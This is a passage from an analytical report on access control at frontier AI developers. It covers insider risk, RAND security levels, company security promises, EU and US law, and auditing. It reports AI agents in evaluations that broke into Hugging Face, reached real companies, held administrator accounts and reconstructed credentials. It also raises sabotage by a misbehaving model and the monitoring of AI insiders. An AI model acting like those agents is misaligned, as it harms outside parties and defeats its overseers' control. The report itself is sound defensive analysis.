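A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how many people can do serious damage alone. If 100 employees can each copy a model's weights, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working for someone else, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. If copying requires two people, the chance that at least two of the 100 are disloyal is about 0.5%. The real chance of two would be higher, since a recruiter who has won over one employee can ask for introductions to others. Two-person approval doesn't protect a research method that one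 person can remember.

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues evidently did not expect access control to be enough. They ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states as the top priority in AI security. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. The experts were asked where progress would help most, not what causes most thefts. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the testing company, which sells security services to AI developers.

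### Which harms have actually happened

Counting incidents is a poor way to measure risk unless different harms are counted separately. A stranger using a restricted model for two weeks is much less serious than a government copying its weights.

| Harm | What known access failures have produced | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a restricted model | Outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview; xAI's leaked keys made similar use possible | Mostly, by revoking access |
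| Theft of research secrets | A hacker took details about OpenAI's technology in 2023; Ding took files on Google's AI supercomputers | No |
| Theft of weights | No confirmed case at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI | No |
| Damage to others | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face; tests run with Irregular reached real companies; Mixpanel lost data about OpenAI's users | Partly |

The evidence is best for damage to others, because the victims are outside the company and can report it themselves. Discussions of AI security usually focus on what thieves might take from a developer, so this is the harm they are most likely to overlook. Shared and stolen credentials both played a part in the Hugging Face break-in.

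Delaney and colleagues add sabotage to the list of possible harms. A disloyal employee or a misbehaving model could corrupt the data, code or tests used to build later models, and the effects could accumulate before anyone noticed. None of the cases in the table involved sabotage of this kind.

Weight theft could be the most damaging outcome because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, the thief can remove the model's safeguards and use it for research or attacks. None of the access failures known by October 2026 at the four companies in the table appears to have led to weight theft.

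Hearing no public report of stolen weights is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the original in place, the thief has every reason to keep quiet, and the victim may not want to tell customers and investors. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a theft had occurred, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard by now if it had. After hearing nothing, they should lower the first estimate only to about 15%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe slow evidence as a general problem with AI risks. Governments that wait for it may leave people exposed, while those that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work.

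Access failures explain much of the publicly known harm, especially harm to outsiders. Their share of the risk of weight theft is unknown because there are no confirmed cases to estimate it from, so it would be a mistake to assume that the share is the same.

### Do AI-driven attackers make small lapses costlier?

In the 2025 data, AI helped attackers with familiar methods more than it gave them new ones. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed were rare, meaning a public catalog listed at most one tool that used each. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these users as a high or critical risk.

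Phishing made up 44% of the techniques these users asked about for gaining access. But phishing's share of actual breaches has barely changed in several years, and Verizon takes this as a sign that AI has not made it much more successful against organizations. The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch and anyone using another company's model.

Mandiant likewise does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. But one of its cases shows how AI can worsen a small lapse, such as leaving a key in a settings file, by helping an attacker find the key. A malicious software package checked whether the victim's computer had AI coding tools installed and, if so, used them to look for configuration files. It also tried to collect tokens for GitHub and for a package registry.

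For common types of key, AI can't make discovery much faster, because strangers already try leaked AWS keys within minutes. It could make more difference to unusual ones. If discovery happens at a steady average rate, the chance that somebody finds a key before its owner revokes it is:

1 − e^(−exposure window ÷ average time to discovery)

Suppose strangers would take a year on average to find and recognize an obscure key. If the key keeps working for 59 days, as the first xAI key did after GitGuardian's email, the chance that someone discovers it in that time is about 15%. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the chance rises to 80%. For a key that works for only one day, the same speedup raises the chance from 0.3% to about 3%. The one-year average and the tenfold speedup are assumptions, but OpenAI's agents reconstructed tokens from a public dataset that people had apparently overlooked,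 so AI has already begun to change the search for obscure credentials.

Both reports cover a period that ended before that incident. Verizon wrote its analysis of AI-assisted attacks in early 2026 and warned that the analysis might be obsolete by publication. It added that by April, AI's results in finding software flaws had impressed leading specialists. Companies were already struggling to keep up. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

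If AI finds software flaws faster than companies can fix them, more intruders will get in without a credential. Basic access control would then prevent a smaller share of break-ins, but it would matter more once an intruder is inside, because the keys and permissions the intruder finds there determine how far the break-in can spread.

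## What developers have promised, what the law requires and who checks

AI developers publish policies on how they protect their models, and some laws now require this. Outsiders rarely see the access records that would show whether a company keeps its promises. A common way to compare these promises is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND introduced in its 2024 report on model weights.

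### RAND's five levels

Each level describes a system that can probably stop a particular class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also does everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Credentials | Insiders | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A separate account for each user, with a second factor for sensitive access | Basic security training | A check on the reputation of important software |
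| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Hardware keys for sensitive systems; frequent removal of unneeded permissions | Not among the attackers considered | A security review of every new vendor |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | No permanent access to sensitive systems; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Background checks for all staff; screening every six months for those with access to weights | Security equal to the developer's own, if a supplier could reach sensitive material |
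| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Long random passwords and keys; a wait of at least a day before changes to the software guarding the weights | Vetting modeled on a US program for people who work with nuclear weapons | No third party may enter the protected systems |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | Nobody works alone on systems that hold weights | Software built in-house or recommended by extremely reliable sources |

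RAND leaves insider threats out of SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. So a company could truthfully claim SL2 and have little defense against an employee who copies files, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

SL3 addresses insiders partly by limiting how many people have access. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 can run their own code on the weights if the system restricts how much data they can take out.

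RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly output quota of one gigabyte. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy out a one-terabyte model. An intruder with 50 researchers' logins would need only 20 months. RAND also warns that a compressed or partial copy might be enough, and advises assuming that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full model. The intruder would then need at most two months. The quota therefore protects the weights only if few accounts have a quota and the company quickly revokes any account that an intruder takes over.

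RAND also wants employees trained to report suspicious behavior by colleagues. It cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. That finding supports the training but also suggests that a company relying on colleagues to notice would miss many thefts.

The scale is a limited test of access control because it concerns the security of model weights. RAND treats sending prompts to a model as one of the safer ways to use it, because the answers don't directly reveal the weights. A developer might protect its weights very well and still give a contractor's key access to every unreleased model. RAND also describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a company that claims SL3 is usually assessing its own security.

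Companies also generally do not announce their level. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, a speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. If so, those developers fell short of SL2, which allows weights only on servers. The speaker offered this as background and named no company, so it is weak evidence about any particular developer.

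### Extending the scale

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels (ISLs) for protecting research methods and renamed the older levels weight security levels (WSLs). A developer that thinks attackers mainly want its weights could reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2. A claim to have reached "level 4" therefore means little unless the company says what that level protects.

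The main way to protect methods is to divide them among teams so that few people know a complete one. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly require ordinary good practice, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already follow. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information and a program to detect disloyal staff. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may have to restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to, and may need government help with vetting.

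*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's outline of SL5, the top level on its scale for securing model weights, into detailed requirements. The draft comes from a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, to stop a state operation equal to 1,000 leading experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

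The draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. People in the top tier would be interviewed, as would their references, and would work in the most sensitive areas only with a second person present. Some would face restrictions after leaving the company. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can get to government security clearances, but leave open whether it is enough.

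Suppliers would have to pass the developer's requirements on to their own subcontractors by contract. Companies often use free software without having any contract with its authors, so the requirements might not cover it. The attack on Mercor came through LiteLLM, a free library.

The draft bases its building requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but it has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Irregular's technology chief, though a listing doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement makes the requirements more likely to be practical, but it also means that the companies under inspection would have helped to write the requirements and would judge part of their own compliance.

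### What the companies have promised

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The word "most" matters because, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders under a state's control, from the attackers that this level of protection was meant to stop.

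Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company has redacted parts of the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it meets the target. All its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps choose the board can read the complete version. Anthropic also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders.

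Anthropic's plans have become more ambitious in at least one respect. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. But it had put little work into the physical security that an isolated network would also need.

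On 31 August Anthropic described a company-wide security effort that had begun in April. The company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access, meaning access that stays on whether or not anyone needs it, to systems holding weights or customer data. Internal services now had to verify each other's identity before communicating, which makes it harder for an intruder who controls one service to pose as another. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their old jobs.

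These changes are sensible, and most came before the July disclosures about Anthropic's evaluations. But Anthropic didn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the changes. Its description would fit a cut from 1,000 accounts to either 900 or 20.

The company also asked every organization that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. One is to keep the API key outside the test environment, so that a model that takes over the test machine won't find the key there. Others cover isolation, monitoring and clear instructions to the model. The published practices don't include named accounts for the evaluators' staff or an end date for access. Those two controls would have mattered most if the Mythos Preview group used a shared or expired account.

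**OpenAI.** In OpenAI's August plan of action, all four measures under the heading "Research-wide network and access protections" concern network connections. The plan covers access control elsewhere, mainly as something to monitor. OpenAI is setting a common standard for recording changes to accounts and permissions across its research systems, adding sensors that detect programs gaining extra rights, and placing decoys to catch intruders. It is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in how those systems are set up.

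Under the plan, the responsible teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an evaluation and let it continue. OpenAI believes its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made this estimate knowing what had happened.

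Much of the plan describes work in progress without giving completion dates, and it doesn't cover offboarding or contractors' accounts. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is broader. Its April 2025 version lists access management, supply chain security and regular outside audits among the protections for the company's more dangerous models.

The 2025 policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ mainly in how precisely they define the protection. Companies revise such policies often, so later versions may differ.

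| Company | Version | Promise on security |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Recommends protection roughly matching a RAND level, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons to SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
| Meta | February 2025 | Limits access to a small group and prevents theft of the most dangerous models as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
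| xAI | August 2025 | Protects critical model information from theft by a motivated attacker who isn't working for a state |

Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to check in principle, because RAND lists what each level requires, including for insiders and suppliers. Meta's wording gives the company the most discretion, because it decides what is commercially practicable. xAI's promise doesn't cover attacks by states. xAI made it a few weeks after a second xAI key leaked through public code, which required no attacker. A promise to stop a type of attacker doesn't commit a company to cancelling a leaked key within any particular time.

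### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for those models and the physical systems they run on. Under the Act as passed, the European Commission could, from 2 August 2026, fine companies that break this rule.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains what "adequate" security might mean. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must demonstrate compliance another way. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's security measures resemble RAND's and include limits on account sharing, a second factor at login and checks on people who could reach the model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and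 Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from being changed or taken by anyone inside or outside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but the company still writes it and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

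New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. SB 53's provision on unauthorized access to model weights requires a report only if the access results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have no duty under that provision to tell California. The EU code is stricter, asking signatories to report a serious security breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days.

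Most of the failures known from 2025 and 2026 would not meet California's test for unauthorized access. The leaked xAI keys and the Mythos Preview case let outsiders use models without copying their weights, and nobody is known to have been injured. A law meant to catch such failures early would also have to cover unauthorized use of unreleased models. That would produce many more reports, including trivial ones, so the law would need a threshold, such as use by someone outside the company for more than a day.

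### Who checks, and what they examine

Outsiders often learn of a broken safeguard only when the company tells them. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this in August 2026 from Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but for eleven months anyone who relied on its public commitments would have misunderstood how contractors were using its models.

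Lawmakers can question developers, but they too depend on what developers tell them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out that the company began reviewing its evaluation records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring at the time. But the office had to rely on Anthropic's account, which did not include the January incident that the company's staff found later.

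Large software companies commonly hold a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, for which an outside auditor examines the company's controls over only a defined set of systems. Customers usually want to know whether their own data is safe, so a company has good reason to choose the systems that run its product.

OpenAI's July incident shows how much such an audit could leave out. The break-in affected the package server and other research systems, but OpenAI says it had no impact on customer data or products. The models involved ran without the safeguards that protect the public service. An auditor who examined only ChatGPT's systems at the end of June 2026 could have found every control working while agents held administrator accounts on the research side.

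A reader of a security audit certificate should ask whether it covers the systems where researchers train and test models, weight storage, machine identities, and the accounts of contractors and evaluators. Extending an audit to research systems would be expensive because they change so often that the findings of a yearly visit may be out of date.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader outside check, based on deep access to information that companies don't publish. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Continuous checks also add a security risk, because an auditor with continuous access to a developer's systems is one more outsider whose credentials someone could steal.

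Auditors can also test access control without reading much confidential material. At SL3, RAND recommends giving a skilled outside team employee credentials and seeing how far it gets. An auditor could test offboarding in a similar way by asking the company to create a fictitious contractor with a login, an API key and an OAuth grant. The auditor would report through the normal channel that the contractor had left, then try each credential after an hour, a day and a week. This would show whether the company's systems actually revoke access, which a written procedure can't show.

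### Numbers worth asking for

Three figures would show much of what the policies leave out, but each can mislead if the company chooses how to count.

**Time to revoke** should be measured from when the reason for access ended. Suppose a labelling firm waits ten days to report that Ines, the contractor in the earlier example, has left, and the developer then cancels her key within two hours. Measured from the report, the time to revoke is at most two hours, but her key worked for more than ten days after she left. The developer should also report its slowest cases, because the median can be low even if a few keys were forgotten.

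**The share of short-lived credentials** depends on whether the company counts programs or credentials. Suppose 50 programs use credentials that last an hour and another 50 use permanent keys. Half of the programs are well protected. But over 30 days the first group receives 36,000 credentials while the second keeps the same 50. The company could therefore report that 99.9% of its credentials were short-lived. It should count programs instead, and report separately on those that can reach weights.

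**Vendor accounts without a named owner** are accounts for which no employee of the developer is responsible. There should be none. A developer that counts only the accounts on its vendor list will miss any that were never added, so the count should start from login and key records and trace each account to an owner. An auditor can check the result by sampling. If 50 of 5,000 accounts have no owner, a random sample of 60 has only about a 45% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

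A company could also publish the number of people and programs that can copy a model's weights without anyone else's approval. Readers could compare that number with RAND's limit of 20 people, although RAND would also have several people approve each full copy.

One objection to publishing such figures is that they would help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its roadmap, and SB 53 lets companies withhold details to protect their security. The objection is strong for some information. An intruder could use a list of vendor accounts without owners to choose which logins to attack, and a thief might try a contractor's key after learning that the company takes a month to cancel them.

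The case for secrecy is much weaker for summary figures. An attacker who learns that a company cancels access within a day for 95% of the people who leave still doesn't know which accounts belong to the other 5% or how to get into them. Capable attackers can also discover slow revocation by trying old credentials, which customers and regulators can't legally do. Developers could therefore publish summary figures and show the details only to an auditor or regulator.

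| Evidence | What the public sees | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke | Share of cases within a day and within a week | Every late case and the systems involved |
| Short-lived credentials | Share of programs, to the nearest 10% | Each permanent key and what it opens |
| Vendor accounts without an owner | The number, published after the company has fixed them | The accounts themselves |
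| Ability to copy weights alone | Whether the number is below a stated limit | The names of the people and programs |

Delaying publication by a few months would reduce the risk further, but the figures would then be out of date. Companies may also have a commercial reason to resist, because a developer that published poor figures would look worse than a rival that published none. Few will therefore publish them unless a law or an industry agreement requires the same figures from everyone.
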